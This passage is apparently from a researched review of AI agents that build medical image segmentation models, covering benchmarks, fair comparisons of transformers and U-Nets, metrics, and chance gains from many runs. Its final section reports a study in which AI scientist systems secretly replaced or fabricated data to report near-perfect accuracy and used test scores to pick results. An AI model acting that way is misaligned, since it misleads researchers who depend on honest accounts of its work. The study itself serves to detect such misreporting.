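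AMID scored an average precision (AP) of 0.49, while the three earlier agents scored 0.08 or 0.09 with GPT-5. AMID's score rises to 0.65 if a predicted box needs to overlap only moderately with the expert's. The top human entry scored 0.40, but on the competition's own test set, so AMID would not necessarily have won.

Liu and colleagues attribute the gain to combining a detector with anatomical knowledge. The explanation makes sense, although they give no score for the detector alone. They also ran AMID on this task with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 instead of GPT-5.5, and it scored 0.25. That is far above the earlier agents' scores but only half the score with GPT-5.5, so AMID doesn't reliably find a solution this good.

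### The scaffold or the language model

In the comparison on 20 tasks, AMID had a newer language model than the earlier agents as well as a different scaffold. Liu and colleagues separated the effects of the two on three tasks by rerunning the earlier agents with GPT-5.5.

| Task | Best earlier agent, GPT-5 | Best earlier agent, GPT-5.5 | AMID, GPT-5.5 | AMID, Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma tissue (PUMA, track 1), Dice | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
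| Diseased teeth (DENTEX), AP | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Brain arteries on MRI (TopCoW), accuracy | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

On melanoma tissue, the newer model accounted for nearly all of the improvement, and AMID added only 0.04 to the best earlier agent's score. On teeth, the newer model made no difference, and the whole gain came with AMID.

The two tasks probably failed for different reasons. The melanoma pipelines had produced nothing useful, which a better programmer can fix. A dental pipeline can run without errors and still score badly because nobody thought to number the teeth by position. Liu and colleagues conclude that AMID's search and verification matter beyond the choice of model. The dental scores support this conclusion, but a lead of 0.04 from single runs does not.

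AMID also combines an imaging library, pretrained models, parallel workers, a reviewer and Codex. The obvious missing comparison is with Codex running GPT-5.5 alone. Codex may explain some of AMID's lead, because it did well on another benchmark without a special scaffold. *Auto-MD-bench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents with the same language model on 15 medical prediction tasks. On a scale where 0 is an uninformative prediction and 1 is a perfect one, Codex scored 0.517 and AIDE 0.474. AI Scientist-v2, a system built for research, scored 0.355, largely because 12 of its 45 runs produced invalid files. All 15 tasks use structured patient data, such as tables and hourly measurements, rather than images, so this is only indirect evidence about AMID.

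Feng and colleagues found the opposite in early 2025, when their specialised system beat the general coding tools by a wide margin. General tools have changed a lot since then, but imaging code that someone has already tested seems to have kept its value. Moris and Orlando's supervised agent did well on melanoma tissue when it worked inside a ready-made training framework. They report that nobody had to edit the modelling code it wrote, though the work took two days instead of one.

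### What the reviewer contributed

Liu and colleagues have not run AMID without its reviewer, so the reviewer's effect is unknown. They list such tests as future work. They also do not report how many attempts the reviewer rejected or how often it was wrong. AMID's valid submissions on all 20 tasks are weak evidence that the reviewer helped, since the earlier agents made valid submissions in 57 of 60 runs.

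A result can also pass every check and still be useless, like the fixed anatomical pattern that AMID submitted for the CT artery classification task. The reviewer accepted it, presumably because the files were complete and the score was computed correctly. Giving the model another patient's scan and checking whether its answer changed is a simple test that would have exposed the problem.

A reviewer can't detect some errors because the dataset lacks the necessary information. The agent that Moris and Orlando used looks for patient identifiers before it divides the data. It found none for the melanoma slides or the skin lesion photographs, so it split them by image. If a patient contributed several images, some may have ended up in training and others in validation, and a reviewer couldn't tell from the code.

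AMID's search log stores "grader feedback" with every attempt, but Liu and colleagues do not specify whether the grader scored validation cases or the test cases behind the published results. If test scores reached the workers, AMID could have selected the attempts that did best on the test, and the published scores would be too high. There are some reasons to think this didn't happen, though they don't settle the question. ReX-MLE gives agents the test scans without labels, the reviewer checks that scores come from the agreed validation protocol, and the paper distinguishes an internal score for cell segmentation from the official one.

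The pretrained models that AMID downloads may have been trained on the test cases, because ReX-MLE takes those cases from data that the competitions had already made public. For cell segmentation, AMID started from a public model called Cellpose-SAM and slightly outscored the top human entry (0.90 against 0.88). Liu and colleagues don't report checking whether that model's training images overlapped with the test cases.

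### Scoring the process in AutoMedBench

There is better evidence that agents need someone to check their work. *AutoMedBench*, a benchmark from June 2026, divides each run into five stages: plan, setup, validate, inference and submit. To do well at validation, an agent has to try its pipeline on a few cases, look at the output, and fix and rerun whatever went wrong. Across thousands of runs, agents scored lowest on this stage and highest on setup. The runs cover segmentation, image enhancement, lesion detection, report writing and questions about images. The rules forbid training, so the benchmark can't show how well agents check a network they trained themselves.

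UC Santa Cruz and NVIDIA publish the scoring formula:

Process = 0.25 × plan + 0.15 × setup + 0.35 × validate + 0.15 × inference + 0.10 × submit

Overall = 100 × (process + task result) / 2

Each part runs from 0 to 1, and for segmentation the task result is based on Dice. An agent that produces masks with a Dice of 0.90 but skips validation gets a process score of 0.65 and an overall score of 77.5, if everything else is perfect. An agent with a flawless process and a Dice of 0.50 gets 75. The overall score is therefore a poor guide to mask quality, and anyone using the benchmark should look at the two halves separately.

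A language model judges the first three stages, which make up three quarters of the process score. One of the paper's main findings is that runs with one tagged error scored 48% lower overall than runs with none. Part of that gap is built into the scoring formula, because an agent that fails to verify its work loses points for validation even if its masks are good.

If language models are weak at verification, a language model used as a reviewer may share the weakness. AMID's reviewer has the advantages of a fixed checklist and independence from the attempt it reviews. Finding out whether that is enough would require planting known errors in the code and counting how many the reviewer finds.

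### When the metric leaves something out

Even a perfect reviewer of this kind would only confirm that an agent had improved the metric it was given. Zhou and colleagues looked at what happens to calibration, which the metric does not measure. A model is well calibrated if, among patients it gives a 20% risk, about 20% have the disease. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between predicted and observed risk, so 0 is perfect. AUROC does not measure calibration because it depends only on how the model ranks patients, and halving every predicted risk leaves that ranking unchanged.

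Codex beat simple baseline models on the main metric in 14 of the 15 tasks, but its average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.086, about three times the baselines' 0.027. Two models that agents built for the same diabetes task had almost identical AUROCs, 0.670 and 0.671, but ECEs of 0.006 and 0.154.

Most of the excess error came from a small number of runs. In 14% of the valid runs, the agent averaged the patients' ranks across models and submitted the result as a probability. Ranks spread evenly from lowest to highest, so the average "risk" comes out at about 50% even in a group where 5% of patients are ill. In another 9%, the agent gave rare outcomes extra weight during training and did not correct the probabilities afterwards.

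Zhou and colleagues fixed this on the diabetes task by adding calibration to the stated objective. Mean ECE fell from 0.172 to 0.016, while AUROC stayed about the same. ECE had varied widely between runs before the change, so a few very bad models account for much of the drop. Still, none of the agents made either mistake once the instructions mentioned calibration.

The same mistakes could easily occur in imaging, where classifiers also output scores that people read as probabilities. The agent that Moris and Orlando used improved its results on rare classes in the melanoma data by showing the network more examples of them, which can distort probabilities in the same way. Moris and Orlando report no calibration figures.

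### Newer models

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, the models behind AMID's results, are no longer the latest. In *HealthAgentBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a Microsoft Research team separate from the one behind AMID, tested six newer models on 75 healthcare tasks, with one attempt at each. Pass rates rose quickly between versions, from 32.0% with Opus 5 to 57.3% with Opus 5.5, and from 34.7% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 50.7% with its GPT-6 Astra.

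In eleven of the tasks, the agent must build a predictive model from patient records or tables of clinical and genetic data, and the model must do at least as well as a reference model built by people. GPT-6 Astra passed all eleven, and every agent passed at least seven. Models this capable will very likely also get better at training imaging networks, but *HealthAgentBench* has no task that requires training one. In its imaging tasks, the agent reads the scans itself.

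Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 each passed 9 of 10 tasks on locating tumour areas in pathology slides, but no agent passed more than 3 of 10 on CT or 2 of 10 on MRI. The CT standard is strict, since the agent has to label every listed abnormality correctly to pass.

Agents read scans poorly, which limits how well they can review a segmentation. An agent that fails most of the CT tasks may still notice that a kidney mask lies on the wrong side of the body, because that is much easier than listing every abnormality on a CT. It would have much more trouble catching an outline that misses the edge of a faint tumour.

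## Comparing transformers with U-Nets for segmentation

An agent that can build a working segmentation pipeline can also replace its U-Net with a newer network and check whether Dice rises. People have published this experiment thousands of times, usually reporting that the new network did better. When other researchers repeated the comparisons on equal terms, most of the new networks no longer beat a well-configured U-Net. At least one transformer has since matched the best convolutional networks. Pretraining on millions of scans clearly improves segmentation, but the best pretrained network for the task is a U-Net.

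### How the newer networks work

*TransUNet* (2021) keeps most of the U-Net. A convolutional network shrinks the image to a small feature map, a transformer relates patches of that map to one another, and a U-Net-style decoder restores the detail.

UNETR replaces the entire contracting half of the U-Net with a transformer. *Benchmarking CNN-based Models against Transformer-based Models for Abdominal Multi-Organ Segmentation* (Bayer, Bhat and Maier, 2026) describes how the network turns each block of the scan into a token (a list of numbers representing the block) and adds a code for the block's position. The tokens pass through 12 transformer layers, and a convolutional decoder combines the outputs of layers 3, 6, 9 and 12 to rebuild the image at full size. UNETR's blocks measure 16 × 16 × 16 voxels, so a crop of 96 voxels on each side becomes only 216 tokens. Each token represents 4,096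 voxels, so a small tumour can get lost inside one block.

Swin UNETR computes attention only within small windows and shifts the windows between layers so information can cross their borders. The amount of computation then grows in proportion to the size of the image instead of the square of that size. Like a U-Net, Swin UNETR halves the resolution at each stage.

Mamba networks replace attention with layers that read the tokens one after another and carry a running summary forward. *SCMamba-SAM*, a paper on one such network, explains that the computation therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. A medical image has no natural reading order, so neighbouring voxels can end up far apart in the sequence, and some versions read the image in four directions to address this. U-Mamba adds Mamba layers to an ordinary convolutional U-Net, either throughout the contracting half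 or only at its lowest level.

An agent can get parts of these designs wrong without causing an error. Attention ignores order, so a transformer without position codes has no information about where each block lay in the image. In *Primus*, Wald, Roy and colleagues (2025) trained one network with different position codes and averaged its Dice scores over four datasets. It scored 0.53 with no code, 0.77 with a learned code for each position, and 0.88 with rotary codes, which build the distance between two blocks into their attention weight. An agent that used only the learned code would get passable masks and might wrongly conclude that transformers are bad at segmentation.

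A transformer can also contribute nothing without anyone noticing. Wald and colleagues replaced the transformer blocks in nine well-known networks with a step that passes its input on unchanged. Four of the networks, including TransUNet, did better without the transformer, and two more lost less than 3% of their performance. In networks like these six, a bug in the transformer code would barely affect the score.

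### What a fair comparison holds equal

To compare two networks fairly, a researcher has to keep everything else the same: preprocessing, patch size, augmentation, pretraining, training length, tuning effort, memory and test cases. Several of these can change the Dice score by as much as switching networks does.

*nnU-Net Revisited* (Isensee, Wald and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how preprocessing can affect a comparison. On ACDC, a set of heart MRI scans, a large version of nnU-Net scored 0.917, while MedNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows some design ideas from transformers, scored 0.927. But MedNeXt used 1 mm voxels, while nnU-Net had set the slice spacing to 5 mm. With 1 mm voxels and patch and batch sizes adjusted to suit, nnU-Net scored 0.926.

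Memory limits the patch size, and larger patches show the network more of the body at once. The same paper tested SegResNet, another convolutional network, on part of KiTS, a set of CT scans with kidney tumours. SegResNet scored 0.837 on one graphics processor and 0.878 with eight processors, larger patches and longer training. The original nnU-Net scored 0.863 after nine hours on one processor, so either network can score higher, depending on the computing power and training time available.

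Pretraining can have a similar effect. STU-Net, a scaled-up U-Net, improved from 0.858 to 0.883 on KiTS after pretraining on a public CT collection, with no change to its design. If only the new network in a study was pretrained, its lead may come from the extra scans.

Identical training settings can still favour one network over another. Bayer and colleagues trained SegResNet, UNETR, Swin UNETR and UNETR++ on 144 abdominal CT scans with the same augmentation, which included mirroring scans from left to right even though the left and right kidneys were separate classes. In a mirrored scan the left kidney lies on the right, so a network can identify it only from neighbouring organs such as the spleen. Three of the networks still scored at least 0.949 on the left kidney, but Swin UNETR scored 0.698, possibly in part because of the mirroring.

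Tuning effort is the hardest condition to equalise, since researchers tend to put more work into their own network than into the baseline. Bassi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Touchstone Benchmark*, name this as a source of bias in published comparisons. Bayer and colleagues collected the scores that different papers report for UNETR on BTCV, a small abdominal CT dataset, and found a range from 0.689 to 0.891. A new network with a Dice of 0.80 could therefore appear much better or much worse than UNETR, depending on which score it was compared with. Tuning probably doesn't explain the whole range, since the original UNETR paper, according to Isensee and colleagues, used extra training data and combined many networks.

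### The nnU-Net Revisited benchmark

Isensee and colleagues tested how many of the claimed improvements over the U-Net remained when networks were compared under equal conditions. They trained 19 configurations of convolutional, transformer and Mamba networks on six public datasets, using five-fold cross-validation with the same splits for every network. Each network had to fit on one graphics processor with 40 GB of memory. Sixteen of the configurations ran in nnU-Net's framework and three in Auto3DSeg, another framework that configures networks automatically. All but one of the 19 started from random weights. The team used a network's own configuration rules if it had any, and its published settings if it didn't. They lowered the learning rate if training didn't converge.

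The table gives Dice scores for some of the networks on the three datasets that the paper recommends for comparisons.

| Network | Type | Kidney tumours (KiTS) | Abdominal organs (AMOS) | Heart (ACDC) | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnU-Net, original | U-Net | 0.860 | 0.886 | 0.915 | 9 |
| nnU-Net ResEnc L | larger U-Net | 0.882 | 0.894 | 0.917 | 35 |
| MedNeXt L | convolutional | 0.883 | 0.896 | 0.927 | 68 |
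| CoTr | transformer hybrid | 0.846 | 0.880 | 0.906 | 18 |
| Swin UNETR | transformer hybrid | 0.813 | 0.838 | 0.913 | 15 |
| Swin UNETR V2 | transformer hybrid | 0.841 | 0.862 | 0.920 | 15 |
| nnFormer | transformer hybrid | 0.759 | 0.816 | 0.924 | 8 |
| U-Mamba, lowest level only | Mamba hybrid | 0.862 | 0.891 | 0.918 | 24 |
| U-Mamba without Mamba layers | U-Net | 0.860 | 0.890 | 0.919 | 24 |

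All four transformer networks scored below the original 2018 nnU-Net on kidney tumours and abdominal organs. The paper's claim that transformers failed to match it in general is slightly overstated, because nnFormer and Swin UNETR V2 both beat it on the heart scans. Their margins were smaller than the improvement nnU-Net ResEnc L got on the same scans from a change of voxel size.

The Mamba comparison is the most convincing because it isolates the new component. U-Mamba beat the original nnU-Net on average, but it also had residual connections (shortcuts that add a block's input to its output), which the baseline lacked. When Isensee and colleagues removed only the Mamba layers, average Dice over the six datasets stayed at 0.871.

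Changing the framework made a bigger difference than any change of network in the table. Swin UNETR scored 0.813 on kidney tumours inside nnU-Net and 0.528 inside Auto3DSeg, even though the Auto3DSeg version started from pretrained weights.

Isensee and colleagues attribute the vanished gains to flaws in how earlier studies tested their networks. Researchers gave the new network advantages the baseline lacked, such as residual connections, extra data or more memory. Many never ran nnU-Net or any other baseline with a proven configuration. The studies used a median of three datasets, and some reported results for only some organs.

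Some popular datasets are also poor at separating good networks from bad ones. On BTCV, a single network's score varied more between folds than average scores varied between networks. On KiTS, AMOS and ACDC, the differences between networks were several times larger than the variation between folds. The ACDC result depends on the Auto3DSeg entries, two of which did very badly. Without them, the two kinds of variation are about equal.

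The conference published its reviews of the paper. One reviewer recommended rejection because the message wasn't new. Another wanted an original method and pointed out that none of the datasets involved thin, tubular structures such as blood vessels. Isensee and colleagues replied that the request for a new method was "real-time evidence for the novelty bias" they were criticising. A third reviewer strongly supported the paper but suspected that transformers would do better with pretraining. The published version restricts its conclusion to networks trained from scratch on datasets of limited size.

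### Later comparisons

*nnU-Net Revisited* comes from the team that develops nnU-Net, so comparisons run by other groups carry extra weight. Bassi and colleagues dealt with unequal tuning by asking inventors to train their own networks. Fourteen teams trained 19 networks on the same 5,195 CT scans, and Bassi's group tested them on 5,903 others without telling the teams which scans it would use. On the 5,160 test scans from Johns Hopkins Hospital, MedNeXt and MedFormer, a hybrid of convolutions and a transformer, performed best, with no significant difference between them. A plain U-Net inside the nnU-Net framework was close behind, and on the right kidney it scored 0.927 against MedNeXt's 0.926.

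*From Claims to Evidence* (Mohammadi Kazaj, Baj and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 networks trained with the same preprocessing, patch size, loss function and number of training epochs. UNETR had the highest Dice score on microscope images, 0.72 against nnU-Net's 0.69, but the lowest on abdominal CT, 0.47 against nnU-Net's 0.78. The best Mamba network scored about the same as nnU-Net, but the Mamba networks took roughly 5 to 20 times as long to train.

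In the comparison by Bayer and colleagues, the convolutional SegResNet scored highest, at 0.945, but UNETR++ reached 0.934 after half as many training steps. A gap of 0.011 on 21 test scans means little. The reference outlines may also favour convolutional networks, because experts produced them by correcting nnU-Net drafts.

The best case for transformers in segmentation comes from Wald and colleagues, who belong to the same group as Isensee. Their PrimusV2 uses blocks of 8 × 8 × 8 voxels, rotary position embeddings and a few convolutional layers that produce the tokens. Averaged over nine datasets, it scored 0.814, compared with 0.815 for nnU-Net ResEnc L, 0.817 for MedNeXt and 0.707 for UNETR. Much of the earlier gap between transformers and U-Nets therefore came from how people had built the transformers.

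PrimusV2's lead over the original nnU-Net, which scored 0.807, calls for caution because it is 0.016 on the four datasets that Wald and colleagues used during development and zero on the five they had left untouched. This may not be a sign of overfitting, since ResEnc L shows almost the same pattern. The four development datasets may show differences between networks more clearly.

Newer networks may have more of an advantage on unfamiliar data. *U-Bench* (Tang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 variants of the U-Net with the original on 28 datasets of 2D images. On the datasets used for training, more than 80% of the variants brought no significant improvement, and the best ones gained only 1–2% on average. On eight datasets from other sources, the best ones gained more than 3%, and the gains were more often significant. Tang and colleagues credit designs that relate distant parts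 of the image. But they kept each network's official pretrained weights where these existed, so pretraining could explain some of the gain.

A model's performance can depend more on which hospital the scans come from than on which network is used. *BenchX* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models for finding pancreatic tumours on 85,355 CT scans and scored them by F1, which is the Dice formula applied to scans instead of voxels. MedNeXt did best overall, followed by VSmTrans, a transformer hybrid, and nnU-Net's ResEnc. Even for the patients on whom it did best, the leading model's F1 was about 0.70 to 0.74 in three of the six cohorts and only 0.30 to 0.35 in the other three.

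Weak baselines also persist. *MedDINOv3* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that its pretrained transformer beats nnU-Net on AMOS by 0.874 to 0.848, but that nnU-Net works on 2D slices. The 3D version scored higher than both in *nnU-Net Revisited*, at 0.886, although the test splits differ. The transformer also worked at a higher resolution, and its pretraining images came partly from AMOS, so they probably included the test scans without their labels.

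Large-scale pretraining has produced a segmentation gain that holds against a strong baseline. In *nnFoundation*, Harsy, Wald and colleagues (2026) pretrained a residual U-Net and a transformer on 2.1 million CT, MRI and PET scans. Across 34 segmentation datasets, the pretrained U-Net scored 0.019 higher than nnU-Net trained from scratch. None of the earlier pretrained models in the comparison beat nnU-Net. The pretrained transformer ranked first on classification, image retrieval and report writing, although its lead over the next-best classifiers was within the margin of error.

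Pretraining doesn't make up for a network layout poorly suited to the data. On a set of thick-slice pancreas scans, a network with a fixed layout scored 0.565 when trained from scratch and 0.618 after pretraining. A U-Net that nnU-Net had adapted to the scans scored 0.637 without pretraining. Harsy and colleagues reached 0.670 by adapting the pretrained network in the same way.

### How the metric can decide the winner

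Changing the metric can reverse the ranking of two networks without any change in their predictions. Missing 2 voxels lowers Dice by 0.11 for a 10-voxel lesion and by 0.001 for a 1,000-voxel organ. If a study averages Dice over patients, a few tiny lesions can determine which network scores higher.

A study's Dice score also depends on whether it averages the patients' scores or pools their voxels first. Suppose a network outlines one patient's 1,000-voxel lesion perfectly and misses another patient's 10-voxel lesion completely. The mean of the two patients' scores is 0.50, but pooling their voxels before computing Dice gives 0.995. Averaging over classes can also obscure a low score for one class. In the comparison by Bayer and colleagues, Swin UNETR's average score of 0.83 would be 0.86 without the left kidney.

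When a patient has no lesion and the network correctly marks nothing, Dice is zero divided by zero, so the scoring code has to skip the patient or assign a value. If the network marks even one voxel, Dice is 0. Suppose 80 of 100 patients have a lesion. Network A averages 0.80 on those 80 and marks a false lesion in 10 of the other 20. Network B averages 0.78 on the same 80 and marks nothing in the other 20. If the study skips the lesion-free patients, A scores higher, 0.80 to 0.78. If it includes them and counts a correct empty mask as 1, B scores higher, 0.82 to 0.74.

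HD95 is undefined when one of the masks is empty, because there is no boundary to measure from. If the code drops these cases, a network that misses a difficult lesion entirely scores better than one that outlines it poorly.

Dice and HD95 can also rank two networks differently on ordinary cases. Suppose an organ is a cube 30 voxels wide, with 1 mm voxels. One network draws it one voxel too small on every side, which gives a Dice of 0.90 and an HD95 of 1.4 mm. Another outlines it perfectly but adds a false cube, 8 voxels wide, 50 mm away. Its Dice is 0.99, but its HD95 is about 50 mm when computed separately in each direction. A surgeon might prefer either result, depending on how easy the false cube is to delete.

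Reversals like this also occur in published results. Normalised surface Dice (NSD) is the share of the two boundaries that lies within a set distance of each other, 2 mm in *nnU-Net Revisited*. On KiTS, U-Mamba beat the same network without Mamba layers on Dice, 0.862 to 0.860, but lost on NSD, 0.833 to 0.836. Li and colleagues' transformer beat nnU-Net on Dice on the same dataset, 0.707 to 0.692, but lost on NSD, 0.627 to 0.649. A researcher or agent that chooses the metric after seeing the scores can often turn a loss into a win. The metric therefore has to be chosen before the scores are seen, and *Metrics reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2024) gives recommendations for choosing it.

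### Agents and fixed training frameworks

An agent that plans its experiments from this literature can easily repeat the literature's mistakes. It may copy a baseline score from a paper that ran the baseline badly, or write a plain U-Net and leave the settings untuned. The general agents in ReX-MLE often overlooked nnU-Net, the baseline that most of the models behind these claims failed to beat.

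A fixed training framework removes some of the risk. In Camyla, which Gao and colleagues built on nnU-Net, the agent introduces a new network by rewriting a single function. The framework supplies the preprocessing, augmentation, loss function and learning-rate schedule. A one-epoch trial run before full training catches networks that crash or run out of memory. The new network then has to beat the best of 14 trained baselines.

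The trial run can't reveal a missing positional encoding, because a transformer without one trains normally but scores badly. Using the same training settings for both types of network may also favour one of them. By default, nnU-Net trains with a learning rate of 0.01, while Wald and colleagues trained their transformers with a different optimiser and a rate of 0.0003. If an agent trains a transformer with settings meant for convolutional networks, a poor score may only reflect the settings.

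Tuning effort also remains unequal. Camyla's agents repeatedly revise their networks in response to the scores, and the system's feedback can include new hyperparameters, while the baselines come already trained. The outcome still depends on the metric. Camyla counts a win if Dice rises by more than 0.005, or if Dice is within 0.005 of the baseline and HD95 is lower, so a network can win with a slightly lower Dice than the baseline.

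An agent could also remove the new component, leave everything else unchanged and retrain the model. This needs little extra code and about as much computing as the original training. If the score doesn't fall, the improvement came from something else, as this test showed for U-Mamba.

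## Chance and the best of many runs

A higher score is sometimes due to luck. Two training runs of the same network on the same scans rarely end with the same score. An agent that trains 20 variants and keeps the best will therefore usually have an apparent improvement to report, even if no variant is better than the baseline.

### Seeds, splits and small test sets

The random seed determines the network's starting weights, the order of the training cases and the random changes that augmentation makes to them. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, found that the scores of popular vision networks vary little between seeds, but that it is surprisingly easy to find a seed that does much better or worse than average. When *LUMA* (2026), a segmentation benchmark on ordinary photographs, retrained several networks with only the seed changed, the standard deviation of IoU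 was 0.49 points on one dataset and 0.11 on another.

The spread can be larger on small medical datasets. *FTU-Seek* (2026), a paper on segmenting structures in tissue slides, trained its baseline with five seeds, each drawing a different random sample of training patches. The standard deviation of Dice was 3.45 points with the fewest patches and 0.54 with the most, where one point is 0.01 on the Dice scale. The test set had two slides.

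The split between training and validation cases adds more variation, because a validation set with few difficult patients raises any network's score. Much of this effect cancels out in comparisons if all candidates share a split, but if an agent makes a new split for each candidate, the one with the easiest validation patients may score highest. A small test set has a similar problem, since a different 60 patients would have given a different average.

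### Twenty tries against a fixed baseline

Suppose run-to-run noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 Dice points, close to the larger figure in *LUMA*. The baseline score is fixed at the true mean, and none of the agent's changes has any effect. A single run then beats the baseline by more than 0.5 points with probability 0.159, and fails to with probability 0.841. For 20 independent runs:

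P(at least one success) = 1 − 0.841²⁰ ≈ 0.97

On average, the best of the 20 runs is 0.93 points above the baseline. The chance that at least one run gains more than one point is 0.37. One point is the median lead that Christodoulou and colleagues found in published segmentation papers.

The result depends heavily on the size of the noise. With a standard deviation of 0.25 points, the chance of a gain above 0.5 points falls from 0.97 to 0.37. The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. Twenty small revisions of one network, all trained with the same seed, tend to score well or badly together, which makes a gain of that size by chance less likely.

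### Thirty new models against fourteen baselines

In practice the baselines are noisy too, and there are often several of them. Suppose an agent trains N new models and M baselines, all equally good, and every score contains independent noise with the same distribution. The highest score is then equally likely to belong to any of the N + M models:

P(best new model beats best baseline) = N / (N + M)

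With 30 new models and 14 baselines, the number Camyla uses, the probability that a new model scores highest by chance is 30/44, or 0.68. This holds for any amount of noise, as long as there are no ties. A system could therefore win on about two thirds of its datasets without having improved anything. The rate would be lower if a win required a minimum margin or if the new models were very similar to each other, and higher if the new models' scores varied more than the baselines'.

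A reader can do this calculation only if the paper reports how many models the agent tried. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) warns that such searching can become "routine and largely invisible" when extra runs take little effort, and recommends that researchers register their plans in advance.

### What untouched test data repair

Suppose the agent uses the validation data to choose one new model and one baseline, then scores both once on the test data. If all the noise comes from the validation cases, the new model's expected lead falls from 0.93 points to zero in the first example, and its chance of winning falls from 0.68 to 0.5 in the second.

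Luck with the seed is different because it can produce a network that really is better and will probably do well on the test data too. A good test result supports using that particular network, but it doesn't show that the new design is better than a U-Net. To show that, the agent has to train both designs with several seeds and compare the averages.

The test data also give this protection only once. If the agent sees the test score, changes the network and tests again, it is using the test data as validation data.

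### Confidence intervals and paired tests

A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for a model's true average. If Dice varies between patients with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average over 62 patients has a margin of error of about ±0.05. Halving that margin takes four times as many patients.

Software can compute such an interval in several ways, some of them unreliable. In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) simulated thousands of test sets from the results of 19 segmentation models and 19 classification models, each on 12 tasks. They counted how often each method's interval contained the true value. A reliable interval needed from a few dozen to several thousand cases, depending on the task and metric. One common method, the BCa bootstrap, often worked well but failed badly for the median. An agent using this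 method could therefore report a misleading interval after switching from the mean to the median, even if its code had no errors.

These intervals show how one trained network's score might change with other test patients, but they leave out the effects of another seed or training set.

To compare two networks on the same patients, researchers use a paired test, which uses the difference in score for each patient. These differences usually vary less than the scores because both networks tend to score lower on the same difficult scans. A common paired test is the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) explains that it measures how consistently one network scores higher, so a tiny gain on nearly every image can be significant while a larger but erratic gain is not. The paper doesn't apply a significance test to its single-seed results because the p-value would describe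 variation between images, not between training runs.

*Medical Image Segmentation based on Deep Active Contour and Mean Curvature Loss* (2026) compares two loss functions, the quantities that training tries to minimise, over five seeds. It reports one test that pairs the results for individual cases, 25 of them on spleen MRI, and another that pairs the five seed averages. The worst seed with the older loss had a Dice of 0.773, against 0.824 for the worst seed with the new one. A comparison based on a single seed could have missed that difference in stability.

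Significance tests don't remove the problem of many tries. If nothing has improved and an agent runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is 64%.

### Unsupported claims in papers by people

Christodoulou and colleagues examined 347 papers from the MICCAI 2023 conference, and two researchers independently extracted the data from each. More than 80% of the papers claimed that their method outperformed the others, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers tested for statistical significance. More than half gave no measure of uncertainty.

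The median lead over the second-best method was 0.01 for both accuracy and Dice. Among papers with a test set, the median size was 500 images for classification and 62 for segmentation. To judge whether such leads could be due to chance, the team estimated the probability that the second-ranked method was really at least as good as the first. For segmentation, the formula is:

P(false claim) = T( −√n × d / √(s₁² + s₂² − 2 r s₁ s₂) )

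Here n is the number of test cases, d is the lead in mean Dice, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two methods' scores. The correlation r is high when both methods do well on the same cases. T is the cumulative distribution function of Student's t with n − 1 degrees of freedom.

If one method leads another by 0.01 on 62 cases, with standard deviations of 0.15 and a correlation of 0.67, the probability of a false claim is about 0.26. With 620 cases, it falls to about 0.02. The correlation is the median that the team measured on public challenge results.

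Many claims were far above the strict 5% threshold behind the team's headline figures. The probability, which by definition can't exceed 50%, was above 30% in 58% of the classification papers and 25% of the segmentation papers. Classification did worse despite its larger test sets because each image is scored only as right or wrong, whereas a segmentation score draws on every voxel. Test sets would have to be at least eight times larger for classification and ten times larger for segmentation to support a typical lead of 0.01.

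These are estimates, because few papers published what the formula needs. The team could include only 43 classification and 131 segmentation papers. They took the correlations from other datasets and filled in missing standard deviations, but the conclusion held when they varied these assumptions. The formula also assumes that each lead came from a single comparison of two fixed networks. If researchers tried many variants on the test set and published the best, their claims are even less reliable than estimated.

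### How two AI scientist systems chose what to report

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested whether two open-source AI systems that write papers, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2, have similar habits. To make sure the language models hadn't seen the task in training, they invented one, which was to decide whether a row of coloured shapes obeys a hidden rule.

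The first experiment tested how the systems choose benchmarks. Each system had to pick four of 20 datasets, whose names did not indicate their difficulty. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist-v2 spread its choices evenly over five levels of difficulty when it was given only the names. When the list also included the best known score on each dataset, 47.1% of its choices came from the easiest level.

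To detect leakage, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so that a model that had not trained on the test data could score only about 80% or 70%. Neither system trained on the test data. But in four of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist-v2 reported accuracies between 97% and 100% after replacing the supplied data with a subset or with data it had made up. Agent Laboratory also replaced data in two runs, and neither paper disclosed it.

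The third experiment offered two equally valid metrics and added label errors that lowered one more than the other. Luo and colleagues found no evidence that either system deliberately picked the more flattering metric. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which metric the instructions listed first. With one metric first, it reported only that metric in all 20 runs, and with the other first, it reported both in 17 of 20. The AI Scientist-v2 sometimes reported a different metric, such as F1, instead of either one.

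Both systems use a language model to score their own runs and decide which to develop or report, and the model has access to the test results. In the last experiment, the researchers took sets of five runs and reversed their test scores, so that the run with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. A model that ignored the test scores would have kept choosing the same run.

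Before the change, The AI Scientist-v2 never chose the experiment with the worst training and validation results. Afterwards it chose that experiment in 49% of 200 trials. Agent Laboratory chose the experiment with the best training and validation results 78.5% of the time before the change and 43.5% afterwards. Both systems were therefore using the test data to select results, even though neither had trained on that data.

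This would be hard to detect from the finished paper. Luo and colleagues gave a language model 200 projects for each of the four problems, half with the problem and half without, and asked it to tell them apart. With the paper alone, it was right 51% of the time, about as good as guessing. Adding the logs and code raised its accuracy to 74%. For leakage, accuracy rose from 45.5% to 80%, although the researchers had planted those errors themselves, which may have made them easier to find. Even with all the material, the model wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects.

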